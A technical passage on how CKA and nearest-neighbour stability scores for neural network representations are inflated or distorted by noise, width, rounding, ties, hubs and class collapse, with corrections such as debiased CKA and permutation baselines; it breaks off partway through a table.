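| Inputs | CKA with 512 features | CKA with 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

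These numbers apply to round noise, which has the same variance in every direction. For other Gaussian noise, the participation ratio of its covariance replaces *p*. If the noise in a layer with 4,096 features has a participation ratio of only 50, the score at 1,000 inputs is about 50/1,050, or 0.05. A wide layer therefore risks a misleadingly high score only if its noise is spread across many dimensions.

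The noise must also be independent between the two layers. This is plausible for two separately trained networks or two runs with different dropout patterns. But in a single run, each layer passes its noise on to the next, so neighbouring layers partly share their noise and CKA also reflects what they share.

### A signal that sinks below the noise

A real layer contains signal as well as noise. Suppose each of two layers has a signal that varies equally along five directions, plus independent round noise in 4,096 features, and a researcher compares them on 100 inputs. The table shows the approximate CKA as the signal shrinks, for unrelated signals and for identical ones.

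| Signal variance relative to noise variance | CKA, unrelated signals | CKA, identical signals |
|---|---|---|
| no noise | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| no signal | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When signal and noise have equal variance, CKA still separates the two cases clearly. The signal's variance is divided among five directions and the noise's among 99, so each signal direction has about 20 times the variance of a noise direction. When the signal has only a tenth of the noise's variance, each signal direction has only twice the variance of a noise direction, and unrelated layers already score 0.85. The total spread is then 1.1 times the noise, so the problem would be visible in the spread-to-noise ratio *T*/*N*.

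With 10,000 inputs, pure noise in these layers would have a CKA of only 0.29. A high CKA that falls steeply as a researcher adds inputs may therefore be the result of noise.

### The permutation baseline

A researcher can measure how much of a score comes from chance by shuffling the rows of one representation, so that each input's activations in the first layer are paired with a random input's activations in the second. The average score over many shuffles is the permutation baseline. For linear CKA, this baseline has an exact formula, so no shuffling is needed.

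Let *K* and *L* now be the centred Gram matrices. Averaging *L* over all possible shuffles replaces every diagonal entry with the mean of the diagonal, and every other entry with the mean of the off-diagonal entries. Since the rows of a centred matrix sum to zero, these two means are tied together, and the averaged matrix is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(L)}{n-1}\,H .$$

Its inner product with *K* is $\mathrm{Tr}(K)\,\mathrm{Tr}(L)/(n-1)$. Shuffling only moves the entries of *L* around, so the norms in CKA's denominator stay the same. The squared trace of a centred Gram matrix divided by its squared norm is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions. The average shuffled score is therefore

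$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{shuffled}}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)\,\mathrm{PR}(Y)}}{n-1}.$$

The formula holds for any two non-constant representations, whatever their distribution, and the noise result follows from it. With 4,096 features of round noise and 100 inputs, the measured participation ratio is about 97, close to the maximum of 99, so the baseline is 97/99, or 0.98. The column for unrelated signals in the table above also shows only the baseline, which rises as noise raises the participation ratio.

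Comparing a high score with the baseline does not reveal whether a few distant inputs caused it. Moving one input in a thousand 30 radii away in both layers raised CKA between otherwise unrelated layers to 0.99 and lowered the participation ratio to 4.4. The baseline was then 4.4/999, or 0.004, so the score looked highly significant. It was significant in a narrow sense, because the same input was extreme in both layers and shuffling breaks that match.

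*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) used the formula to explain a difference in CKA between two image encoders. ProcGen is a set of video games whose levels a program generates, and Keshari trained agents to play them with either a standard convolutional encoder or one that also combines features from several scales. Keshari then computed CKA between each encoder's activations on 1,024 frames from training levels and its activations on 1,024 frames from new levels. In the game fruitbot, the standard encoder scored 0.144 and the multiscale one 0.042, a ratio of 3.44.

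The two encoders' permutation baselines were 0.023 and 0.008, and the formula matched actual shuffling to three decimal places. After dividing each score by its own baseline, the standard encoder's score was only 1.14 times the other's, and it was lower in one of three training runs. Most of the difference in raw scores came from the participation ratios, which were about 23 and 7.

Both scores were still several times their baselines, but Keshari rejected the comparison as invalid because CKA requires row *i* to be the same input in both matrices, and these rows came from different frames. Keshari then compared training levels with other training levels. The standard encoder scored 0.251, nearly the same as the 0.259 it scored when training levels were compared with new ones (both on 512 frames). Frames at the same position in the two lists came from similar moments in play, so the rows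 were matched in time. A score above the permutation baseline shows that the pairing of rows carries some information, but not what that information is.

### Debiased CKA

The inflation comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrices. Each input's inner product with itself is positive in both layers, so these entries add to the numerator whether or not the layers' representations are similar. Debiased CKA leaves them out. According to Chun and colleagues, the most widely used version is based on an estimator of HSIC that Song and others published in 2012.

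To compute it, set the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and call the result $\mathring K$. Then centre the remaining entries with constants that allow for the missing diagonal:

$$K^U_{ij}=\mathring K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}\mathring K_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}\mathring K_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}\mathring K_{kl}\qquad(i\neq j),$$

with zeros on the diagonal. Debiased CKA is the cosine between $K^U$ and $L^U$. It needs at least four inputs.

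If all inputs lie equally far from the mean, this procedure has a simple meaning: it subtracts from each centred Gram matrix the average of all its shuffled versions. Write $\mu_{XY}$ for the permutation baseline between *X* and *Y*, and $\mu_{XX}$ and $\mu_{YY}$ for the baseline of each layer with itself. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{\mathrm{CKA}-\mu_{XY}}{\sqrt{(1-\mu_{XX})(1-\mu_{YY})}} .$$

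The numerator of debiased CKA averages zero over shuffles, so unrelated layers score about 0 at any width. For the identical signals in the table, debiased CKA is 0.87 when the signal has a tenth of the noise's variance, 0.07 when it has a hundredth, and 0 when no signal is left. Debiasing keeps noise from inflating the score, but the score can't show that two layers share a signal when that signal is much weaker than the noise, so a debiased score near 0 for a collapsed layer is not evidence that the layers encode different things.

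Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for unrelated layers, so unrelated layers score below 0 about as often as above it. For high-dimensional noise with equal variance in every direction, the standard deviation of the score is about $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. This is 0.014 with 100 inputs and 0.17 with 10, so a score of −0.1 on 10 inputs could easily arise by chance.

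The denominator also causes problems, because it approaches 0 as the noise grows relative to the signal and the baselines approach 1. When the signal has a hundredth of the noise's variance, the denominator is about 0.026, so an error of 0.001 in the plain score, from rounding for instance, changes the debiased score by about 0.04. If the activations are exactly constant, the debiased score is 0/0, as is plain CKA.

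### Random matrices and brain recordings

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows this inflation with random numbers. The paper compares a fixed random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with random matrices that have the same number of inputs but between 10 and 250,000 features. Plain CKA rose with the number of features, although the matrices were unrelated. Debiased CKA stayed at zero, as did a related score that drops the diagonal.

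The formula for independent noise gives a score of 0.07 at 10 features, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. The score cannot exceed 0.71 in this design because the fixed matrix has only as many features as inputs. It approaches 1 only when both matrices have many more features than inputs.

Murphy and colleagues then tested CKA on brain recordings, which often have few inputs and many features. They compared two image networks with brain scans and magnetic recordings of people looking at pictures. The scans used one picture from each of 720 categories, and the magnetic recordings used one from each of 1,854. Plain CKA was only slightly higher for correctly paired scans than for shuffled ones, and it did not differ between paired and shuffled magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data. It was small but positive for correctly paired scans in some brain areas, and it reproduced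 a pattern known from earlier research, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that plain CKA responds partly to the general structure of brain data, because shuffled recordings scored differently from random numbers. The permutation formula supports a more specific explanation: the two have different participation ratios. The baseline depends only on the number of inputs and the participation ratios of the data and the network layer. Shuffling preserves the recordings' participation ratio, and a random matrix of the same size usually has a higher one.

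The same inflation appears in language model activations that do contain a signal. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave a language model 1,024 image captions and averaged its activations over the text it generated for each. They compared these averages with an image model's vectors for the matching pictures. Then they added round noise to the averages, shuffled the pairing of captions and pictures, or did both.

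Plain CKA rose when Wang and colleagues added noise or shuffled the pairs, although neither change creates a real correspondence. Debiased CKA was correctly higher for the clean averages than for the noisy ones when the pairs were correct, and showed no advantage for the clean averages when the pairs were shuffled. The permutation formula predicts the effect of noise, since noise raises the participation ratio and therefore the baseline. Shuffling alone leaves both participation ratios unchanged, so the formula would explain a rise from shuffling only if the original score was below its baseline.

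### Bias from sampling features

Debiased CKA corrects for having few inputs, but not for having few features. Neuroscientists face this second problem because they record only a small part of a brain region's neurons. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA then underestimates the similarity of the full populations. When every neuron has the same variance, the expected score is approximately the true CKA multiplied by

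$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}},$$

where $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of recorded neurons and $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are the participation ratios of the full populations. With 200 recorded neurons and a participation ratio of 300 on each side, two perfectly aligned populations score only 0.40. Adding inputs does not help.

The cause resembles the earlier one. Each squared norm in the denominator includes terms that pair a neuron with itself, and these terms make the denominator too large. The numerator has no such terms if the two sets of neurons are separate. Chun and colleagues' own estimator removes the terms from the denominator.

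The new estimator was tested on electrode recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. When the electrodes in one brain region were split into two groups, the true similarity between the groups should have been 1. Plain and debiased CKA both gave scores well below 1 that depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two monkeys, it gave a similarity of about 0.6 for an early visual area, 0.45 for an intermediate one and 0.3 for a late one.

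Chun and colleagues also correct Murphy and colleagues, who took debiased CKA's score of zero for random matrices as a sign that debiasing makes CKA independent of the number of features. The score is zero because the true similarity is zero, and multiplying zero by a factor that depends on the number of features still gives zero. When layers share a signal, that factor changes the score.

Researchers can usually record every neuron in a layer of an artificial network, so they do not need the correction to compare those particular layers. It becomes relevant if they measure only a random subset of the features. The correction is also poorly suited to a collapsed layer. For pure independent noise, the corrected squared norm has an expected value of zero, so the estimate can be negative and have no real square root, or be slightly positive and make the score very large.

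### Re-testing the claim that models converge

Greater width inflates similarity scores, which can create a false trend when researchers compare models of different sizes. Huh and colleagues argued that language and vision models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. But more capable models also tend to be wider, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. Gröger and colleagues tested whether the trend remains after correcting for chance.

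They shuffle the inputs many times and set a threshold $\tau$ that chance alone exceeds at most 5% of the time. A raw score *s* above the threshold becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},$$

and a score below it becomes 0. A perfect match stays at 1. Unlike the debiased estimator, this method works for any score with a known maximum, including neighbour scores.

Depth also inflates the results. Huh and colleagues had reported the highest score among all pairs of layers from two models, and deeper models have more pairs and so more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues built pairs of random, unrelated models with eight times as many features as inputs and between 2 and 128 layers. The highest CKA grew with the number of layers. Correcting each pair of layers separately did not solve the problem. They solved it by applying the same shuffle to all layers of one model, finding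 the highest score again, and using the distribution of these maxima to set the threshold. Shi and colleagues attribute part of the lost trend to this step.

The main test used 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The ratio of features to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so for noise with equal variance in every direction, the chance level of CKA would range from 0.16 to 0.89. Real layers vary in fewer effective dimensions, so their chance levels differ less, but the bias is in the same direction.

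After calibration, CKA's correlation with capability fell by nearly half, while the neighbour score's barely changed. Gröger and colleagues found a similar drop, from 0.89 to 0.39, for Procrustes similarity, which measures how closely a rotation can align one representation with another. The neighbour score was only slightly inflated before calibration, because its chance level does not depend on width.

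In a further test, CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distances between nearby inputs, showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models increasingly agree on which inputs are near each other, but not on how near they are. Video models showed a similar pattern, though the trend in shared neighbours was clear only for the larger ones.

The calibration assumes that all shuffles are equally plausible when there is no real relationship. Gröger and colleagues note that when inputs come in groups, the shuffles need to preserve those groups. In Keshari's game frames, for example, the order of the frames created a match that an ordinary shuffle destroyed, so the score looked meaningful.

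### Noise in only one layer

Noise in both layers raises CKA towards 1, but noise in only one layer lowers it. If we start with the identical five-dimensional signals from the table and add the noise to just one layer, CKA with 100 inputs is 0.98 when signal and noise have equal variance, 0.56 when the signal has a tenth of the noise's variance, and 0.26 when it has a hundredth.

The score again approaches the permutation baseline. The clean layer has a participation ratio of 5 and the noisy one about 97, so the baseline is $\sqrt{5\times97}/99$, or 0.22. With 1,000 inputs it would be 0.06. A network that collapses during training may therefore first appear to move away from a healthy reference network. If the reference then collapses as well, the score rises back towards 1, although neither network has recovered.

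The added activity does not have to be random. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to train networks to solve a task differently from a reference network, by penalising similarity to it. They point out that CKA would be a bad penalty because a network could keep a complete copy of the reference solution in some dimensions and fill the others with strong activity unrelated to the task. This would drive CKA arbitrarily close to 0 without changing the solution. Random noise with more dimensions than inputs cannot push the score quite that low, because it inevitably overlaps with the signal, but structured activity can avoid the overlap.

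Qian and Pehlevan instead penalised how well a linear map could predict the reference network's activity from the new network's. This measure can detect a copy of the reference activity even when the new network has extra activity, because the map can give the extra activity zero weight. The same test can detect a signal that survives in a noisy layer, but it needs many more inputs than features. With at least as many independent noisy features as inputs, a linear map can fit any target perfectly, so the test indicates a match even when no signal is left.

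## Why nearest neighbours become noise

An input's neighbour set changes when an input outside the set becomes closer than one inside it. Shrinking all distances by the same factor preserves every neighbour set but narrows the gaps between distances. Noise from dropout or rounding may not shrink with them. Once the noise exceeds the gaps, it determines which inputs count as neighbours, and neighbour stability falls towards its chance level.

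### Two candidates for one place

Suppose an input has two candidates for its nearest neighbour, at distances of 1.0 and 1.1 times the cloud's spread *S*. Noise adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each distance. The error in the difference between the two distances then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, and the farther candidate comes out closer with probability

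$$P(\text{swap})=\Phi\left(-\frac{0.1\,S}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Spread divided by noise, $S/\sigma$ | Chance of a swap |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 0 |
| 30 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.47 |

If the cloud shrinks a hundredfold and the noise stays the same, the input moves from the top row to the bottom one, where its nearest neighbour is almost random. If the noise shrinks by the same factor, the ratio stays at 100 and the input stays in the top row.

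The table compares a noisy representation with a noise-free one. Usually both are noisy, and they disagree when exactly one of them swaps the two candidates, which happens 36% of the time at a ratio of 10. With only two candidates, disagreement cannot rise above about 50%, but in a test set of 1,000 inputs there may be hundreds of candidates for each place.

### A guarantee from the gap

Let $\gamma$ be the difference between an input's distances to its *k*-th and (*k*+1)-th nearest neighbours. *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (Sumiya, 2026) proves that the input's *k* nearest neighbours stay the same if every input moves by less than $\gamma/4$.

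Let *r* be the farthest that any input moves. The distance between two inputs then changes by at most 2*r*, since each can move by at most *r*. A neighbour can recede by at most 2*r* while an outsider approaches by at most 2*r*, so the gap between them narrows by at most 4*r*. If *r* is below $\gamma/4$, the gap stays positive and every neighbour remains closer than every outsider.

A neighbour is guaranteed to stay closer to an input than an outsider only if each point moves less than a quarter of the gap between their distances from the input. If the input is at 0 on a line, its neighbour at −1 and the outsider at 1.1, the gap is 0.1, so movements below 0.025 are safe. But if the input moves right by 0.03 and the other two move left by 0.03, the neighbour is 1.06 away and the outsider is 1.04 away, so the outsider is now closer.

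The theorem holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, but its limit is very cautious. Sumiya applied it to 585 particles in a simulated fluid, each described by two standardised features at three moments. The smallest gap at *k* = 5 was about four millionths, so the guarantee for all the neighbour sets together covers only movements of up to about one millionth. Rounding a value near 1 to bfloat16 can change it by thousands of times that amount.

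Neighbour sets often stay the same under much larger movements, because the theorem allows for the worst possible directions. In a layer with 4,096 features, a random movement has only about 1/64 of its length along the line between two given inputs. The rest is perpendicular to that line, and it lengthens all the distances by similar amounts and hardly changes their order.

For the image networks that Shi and colleagues trained, a related worst-case bound guaranteed agreement between the 10-neighbour sets of at most 4.7% of inputs. Yet in all 96 pairs of networks trained on 250,000 images with weight decay, the neighbour sets agreed to within a tolerance the researchers had fixed in advance.

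### How many neighbours change on average

To describe the typical case, Shi and colleagues take one input and a cutoff distance from it in the second representation. They count how many of the input's *k* neighbours from the first representation lie beyond the cutoff and how many other inputs lie within it. The number of replaced neighbours is always between these two counts.

For example, suppose 3 neighbours have moved out and 5 outsiders have moved in, so that *k* + 2 inputs lie within the cutoff. The new neighbour set is the closest *k* of these, so it loses at least the 3 that moved out and gains at most 5 outsiders.

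Shi and colleagues then choose the cutoff at which both counts have the same expected value, $\kappa$. If the distances in the second representation are independent of one another given those in the first, the expected number of replaced neighbours is within $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$ of $\kappa$. With $\kappa=2$, that number is between 1 and 3.

A rougher argument turns $\kappa$ into a simple formula. Let *d* be the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which inputs vary locally, and let $\rho$ be the distance to the *k*-th neighbour. The number of inputs within a given distance grows as that distance to the power *d*, so a thin shell of thickness *t* at the boundary contains about $dkt/\rho$ inputs. If the distances near the boundary shift by $\delta$ on average, after removing any shift they all share, about $dk\delta/(2\rho)$ neighbours cross outwards. Dividing by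 *k* gives the share of neighbours lost:

$$1-s_k\approx\frac{d}{2}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\rho}.$$

With ten dimensions and a typical shift of 1% of the neighbour distance, about 5% of neighbours change. If the cloud shrinks to half its size while the noise stays the same, about 10% change. The formula works only while the fraction of neighbours that change is small.

Shi and colleagues call their derivation of this formula heuristic. They planned to test the crossing law on new data but did not, because every method they tried for estimating the law's inputs failed a preliminary check on synthetic data.

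The formula compares the noise with the distance to the neighbours, which can be much smaller than the width of the cloud. In a uniform cloud of 10,000 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours of an input near the centre lie within about half of the cloud's radius in ten dimensions and within 3% of it in two. A typical shift of 1% of the radius replaces about 10% of neighbours in ten dimensions and 30% in two. CKA would hardly change in either case, because it depends mainly on the large distances. The nearest neighbours in a collapsing layer can therefore change while the layer's CKA with a healthy copy is still close to 1.

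Adding inputs has a similar effect, because each input's ten nearest neighbours get closer until noise of a fixed size is larger than the distance to them. Shi and colleagues conjecture that the score then tends to 0.

Shi and colleagues measured pairs of vision and language models and found that the median score at *k* = 10 fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The chance level fell even faster, so the score rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. When they compared scores at the same ratio of *k* to the number of inputs, the medians for *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 differed by at most 4%.

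### Rounding in language models

Rounding alone can change neighbour sets in layers that have not collapsed. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on film reviews, text messages and questions, and changed only the batch size, which is the number of texts the GPU processes at once. Batch size affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Because the GPU rounds intermediate results, the same text gets slightly different activations.

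In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved a typical activation vector at the end of the prompt by 0.5% to 1.3% of the vector's length. CKA between the two runs was at least 0.995, but the overlap between 10-neighbour sets was about 0.95. In float16, which has three more bits of precision, the vectors moved about an eighth as far and the overlap was 0.99.

Larger neighbourhoods were more stable:

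| Position in the text | Overlap, 5 neighbours | Overlap, 50 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 94.2% | 95.9% |
| Twentieth generated token | 43.5% | 50.6% |

This agrees with the formula, because the fiftieth neighbour is farther away than the fifth and the same noise is smaller by comparison.

The percentages are average Jaccard overlaps, not the percentage of neighbour sets that stayed the same. If one member of a 5-neighbour set is replaced, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%, so an average of 94.2% means that at most about 17% of these sets changed. If one member of a 50-neighbour set is replaced, the overlap is 49/51, or 96.1%, so an average of 95.9% corresponds to about one replaced neighbour per set.

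The large drop by the twentieth token has a different cause. Rounding sometimes reversed a near-tie between the two highest-scoring next tokens, and because the models always chose the highest-scoring one, the two runs then continued with different text. In bfloat16, the two runs were on different tokens by the twentieth step for a quarter of the inputs.

A simple calculation estimates how much of the drop the different text explains. Suppose a share *q* of inputs are on different tokens and keep none of their neighbours, while rounding has no other effect. Each remaining input keeps a share 1 − *q* of its neighbours, which gives a Jaccard overlap of (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*). The average overlap over all inputs is then (1 − *q*)²/(1 + *q*).

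| Model and format | Inputs on different tokens | Overlap expected from different text alone | Measured overlap, 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, bfloat16 | 21.6% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, bfloat16 | 25.1% | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-3-4B, bfloat16 | 26.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, float16 | 3.3% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-8B, float16 | 4.0% | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The calculation comes within 0.03 of every measurement, so the difference in text explains nearly all of the drop. In 32-bit precision, where no text diverged, the overlap was 1.00. To measure the noise floor at later tokens, a researcher should therefore give both runs the same text instead of letting each generate its own.

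### Ties and sort order

When a layer is exactly constant, neighbour stability can be perfect instead of random. All distances are zero, so all inputs tie. Many programs rank inputs with a stable sort, which leaves tied items in their original order. With 1,000 inputs and *k* = 10, such a program returns inputs 1 to 10 as the neighbours of input 500. It returns the same ten for any other constant layer, so neighbour stability between two constant layers is exactly 1.

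Some programs find the *k* + 1 nearest inputs and discard the first, assuming it is the input itself. In a constant layer, these programs discard input 1 for every input, so input 5 becomes its own neighbour. Two constant layers still score 1.

Breaking ties at random removes the artefact, because the expected score is then the chance level. One can also check for the artefact by renumbering the inputs at random in one representation, finding the neighbours, and translating the numbers back. This changes the neighbours that come from the sort order but leaves genuine neighbours the same.

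Ties can also appear before a layer is exactly constant. If the activations vary by only a few rounding steps, many inputs may have identical vectors. As a layer collapses in bfloat16, neighbour stability may therefore first fall as noise reorders the neighbours, then return to 1 as ties become common. Sumiya's theorem gives no guarantee for a tied neighbour set, because the gap $\gamma$ is zero.

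Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, point out that neighbour scores are ill-defined when ties leave no unique set of neighbours. They propose the triplet similarity index, which takes an input A and two others, B and C, and checks whether the same one of the two is closer to A in both representations. The index is the share of triplets for which this is true. It averages about 0.5 for unrelated representations without ties, whatever the number of inputs or features.

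However, the triplet index does not solve exact collapse. It counts a tie in both representations as agreement, so comparing two constant layers gives a score of 1, while comparing a constant layer with a layer without ties gives 0.

### Crowded distances and hubs

Neighbours can also be fragile in a layer that is far from collapse. Distances in many dimensions tend to be nearly equal, an effect called distance concentration, so a little noise can change which point is nearest. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates the effect with 10,000 distances between random points from a standard normal distribution. In 300 dimensions, most of these distances are close to 25 and none is below 20.

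The usual measure of concentration is the relative variance of the distances, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. For standard normal points it is about 0.18 in 3 dimensions and 0.002 in 300. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2026) restates two classic results. Beyer and others proved in 1999 that if the relative variance tends to zero as dimensions are added, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1. Durrant and Kabán proved in 2009 that, for a large enough dataset, this ratio does not tend to 1 if the relative variance does not tend to zero.

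In the formula for lost neighbours, concentration comes with a large *d*, while collapse under fixed noise raises $\delta/\rho$. With a typical shift of 0.1% of the neighbour distance, the formula gives a loss of 0.5% in 10 dimensions and 15% in 300. Enlarging the cloud a thousandfold without changing the noise would reduce the loss in both cases, but it would not change the relative variance, which does not depend on scale.

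A researcher can tell concentration from leftover noise by measuring both the relative variance and the ratio of the spread to the noise floor. A low relative variance with a spread far above the noise floor suggests concentration. When only high-dimensional noise is left in a layer, both numbers are low.

Cosine similarities close to 1 do not prove that representations have collapsed, because an offset shared by all the vectors can also produce them. Ayli, Jalloul and colleagues (2025) found in *UISearch* that standard image encoders gave different software screenshots cosine similarities near 1.0, and called this representation collapse.

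Concentration also creates hubs, which are inputs that appear in the neighbour lists of very many other inputs. When all points are almost equally far apart, a point slightly closer to the mean is slightly closer to nearly all the others. Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models, using 50,000 short text fragments from each of three collections. They compared the fragments' last-layer vectors by Euclidean distance and listed each fragment's ten nearest neighbours. They defined a hub as a fragment that appeared in at least 100 of these lists, ten times the average. The hubs they found were neighbours of fragments with unrelated meanings.

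Hubs make neighbour stability harder to interpret. If the same few inputs lie near the mean in two layers, they can appear in many neighbour lists in both layers and raise the score well above chance. As with a shared far input, the score would be significant in a permutation test, even though it mainly reflects how close each input is to the mean. A hub that moves slightly away from the mean in one layer can also drop out of many lists at once and lower the score.

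Hubs can also form without concentration. When Nielsen and colleagues compared the vectors for words and word pieces in the models' vocabularies, three of the five models had hubs but no concentration. In one of the three, Llama-3-8B, the top hubs were "junk" tokens such as long runs of block symbols.

### Neighbours by dot product

Some programs treat the inputs with the largest dot products, rather than the smallest distances, as the nearest neighbours. A vector's length then matters as well as its direction. For example, if A = (1, 1), B = (1.1, 0.9) and O = (50, 0), then B is 0.14 away from A and the outlier O is 49 away. But A's dot product is 2 with B and 50 with O, so O counts as A's nearest neighbour.

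An outlier with a large enough norm enters the nearest-neighbour list of almost every input on its side of the origin. When the whole cloud lies on that side, the outlier enters every list. It takes one of the ten places in each list at *k* = 10, so it lowers neighbour stability by about 0.1. Ten such outliers can fill every list and reduce the score to almost 0.

Soares and colleagues moved 20 of 1,000 random points in random directions and compared the result with the original points. As the 20 points moved farther, neighbour stability by dot product fell to nearly 0, although the other 98% of the points had not moved. With Euclidean distance, it stayed close to 1. Because the outliers moved in random directions, about ten of them would lie on any given point's side of the origin on average, enough to fill most of its list of ten nearest neighbours. The result was the same with 10,000 activation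 vectors from an image transformer.

Dot products also fail under point collapse, even without outliers or noise. Write each activation vector as the mean *m* plus a small difference $a_i$. Then

$$x_i\cdot x_j=\|m\|^2+m\cdot a_i+m\cdot a_j+a_i\cdot a_j .$$

When we rank the neighbours *j* of one input *i*, the first two terms are the same for all of them. As the differences shrink, the last term becomes negligible beside $m\cdot a_j$, which does not depend on *i*. For every input, we therefore rank the others in the same order, by how far they lie in the direction of the mean, so all inputs get almost the same neighbours. The score then compares the same two lists of *k* inputs, one from each layer, *n* times.

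Centring the activations removes the shared list. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the advantage of long vectors, so ranking neighbours by dot product gives the same order as ranking them by Euclidean distance. Shi and colleagues report that Huh and colleagues, who popularised the neighbour score for comparing models, clip extreme values and scale the vectors to length 1.

### Lost or merely unresolved

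Neighbour stability near chance can mean that the network no longer distinguishes the inputs, or that it distinguishes them by differences smaller than the noise. The score is the same in both cases because noise determines the nearest neighbours.

Reducing the noise can reveal remaining structure. If the noise comes from dropout, averaging each input's activations over 100 runs reduces it tenfold. For the two candidates at the start of this section, with a spread equal to the noise, the chance of a swap then falls from 0.47 to 0.24. Averaging over 10,000 runs brings that chance close to 0. If neighbour stability between two such averages rises with the number of runs, the layer has kept some structure. If it stays at chance level, the structure may be gone or may be too small for that many runs to detect.

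Averaging does not help when every run rounds the numbers the same way, but rerunning the network at higher precision can show whether the differences exist.

Activations can remain useful even when their nearest neighbours are unstable. Khatri trained simple classifiers on activations to detect spam or judge whether a film review was positive. Changing the batch size lowered 10-neighbour overlap at the end of the prompt to 0.95, but changed only 0.14% of the classifiers' predictions. The classifiers depend on differences between groups of texts, which can be much larger than the gaps between neighbours. Similarly, inputs within a collapsed class can change neighbours while the classes stay far apart.

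A low neighbour stability between two checkpoints of a network is evidence of a real change only if each checkpoint scores much higher when compared with itself across noisy runs. If two noisy runs of the same checkpoint have a neighbour stability of 0.6, noise alone could explain a score of 0.6 between that checkpoint and a later one. If both checkpoints score 0.95 when compared with themselves, that kind of noise cannot explain a drop to 0.6.

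## High similarity without stable geometry

A researcher who finds a CKA close to 1 between two checkpoints of a network may conclude that its geometry is stable, meaning that the inputs have kept the same arrangement relative to one another. This conclusion needs three premises:

1. The spread of the activations is well above the noise floor in both representations.
2. The variance does not come from a few inputs or a single direction.
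3. Any change that matters for the researcher's question would noticeably lower the score.

High-dimensional noise violates the premise about spread, and a far input violates the one about the source of the variance. Measures such as the spread-to-noise ratio and the participation ratio can reveal both problems. The premise about sensitivity is harder to check because it can fail in a layer that looks healthy by these measures, as happens in class collapse.

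### Two fully collapsed networks

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) first described class collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets and kept training them long after they classified almost every training image correctly.

As the activations within each class clustered more tightly in the last layer before the classifier, the class means moved towards a symmetrical arrangement. In this arrangement, the means are equally far from the overall mean, and the angles between them, measured from the overall mean, are equal and as wide as possible. Three such means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With *C* classes, the cosine between any two centred means is −1/(*C* − 1).

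This symmetry fixes the Gram matrix up to scale. For example, a fully collapsed network might receive 1,000 inputs, 100 from each of 10 classes, and have class means at distance 1 from the overall mean. The inner product of two centred activation vectors is then 1 if the inputs share a class and −1/9 otherwise. If a second fully collapsed network has class means that point in other directions and lie at distance 4, its inner products for the same inputs are 16 and −16/9. The two Gram matrices are proportional, so CKA is exactly 1, whatever else the networks have learned about individual images.

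This score passes the usual checks. The participation ratio is 9 in both networks, and all inputs are equally far from the mean. The permutation baseline is only 9/999, or 0.009, and debiased CKA is also 1.

Neighbour stability can be low even when similarity scores are high. Real classes never shrink to exact points, so each input still has nearest neighbours. If the remaining differences within a class are unrelated in the two networks, an input's 10 nearest neighbours in each network are in effect an independent random draw from the 99 other members of its class. The expected overlap is then 10/99, or about 0.10. This is chance level within a class but ten times the chance level for the whole test set, which is 10/999. A researcher who used the overall chance level would wrongly conclude that the networks agree on fine detail. Shuffling inputs only within their classes gives the right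 baseline.

The two scores can diverge even when collapse is incomplete. Suppose the class means are symmetrical, and the variation within classes is Gaussian, spread equally over 50 other directions, and unrelated between the two networks.

| Share of variance inside classes | CKA | CKA after subtracting class means | Neighbour stability, 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
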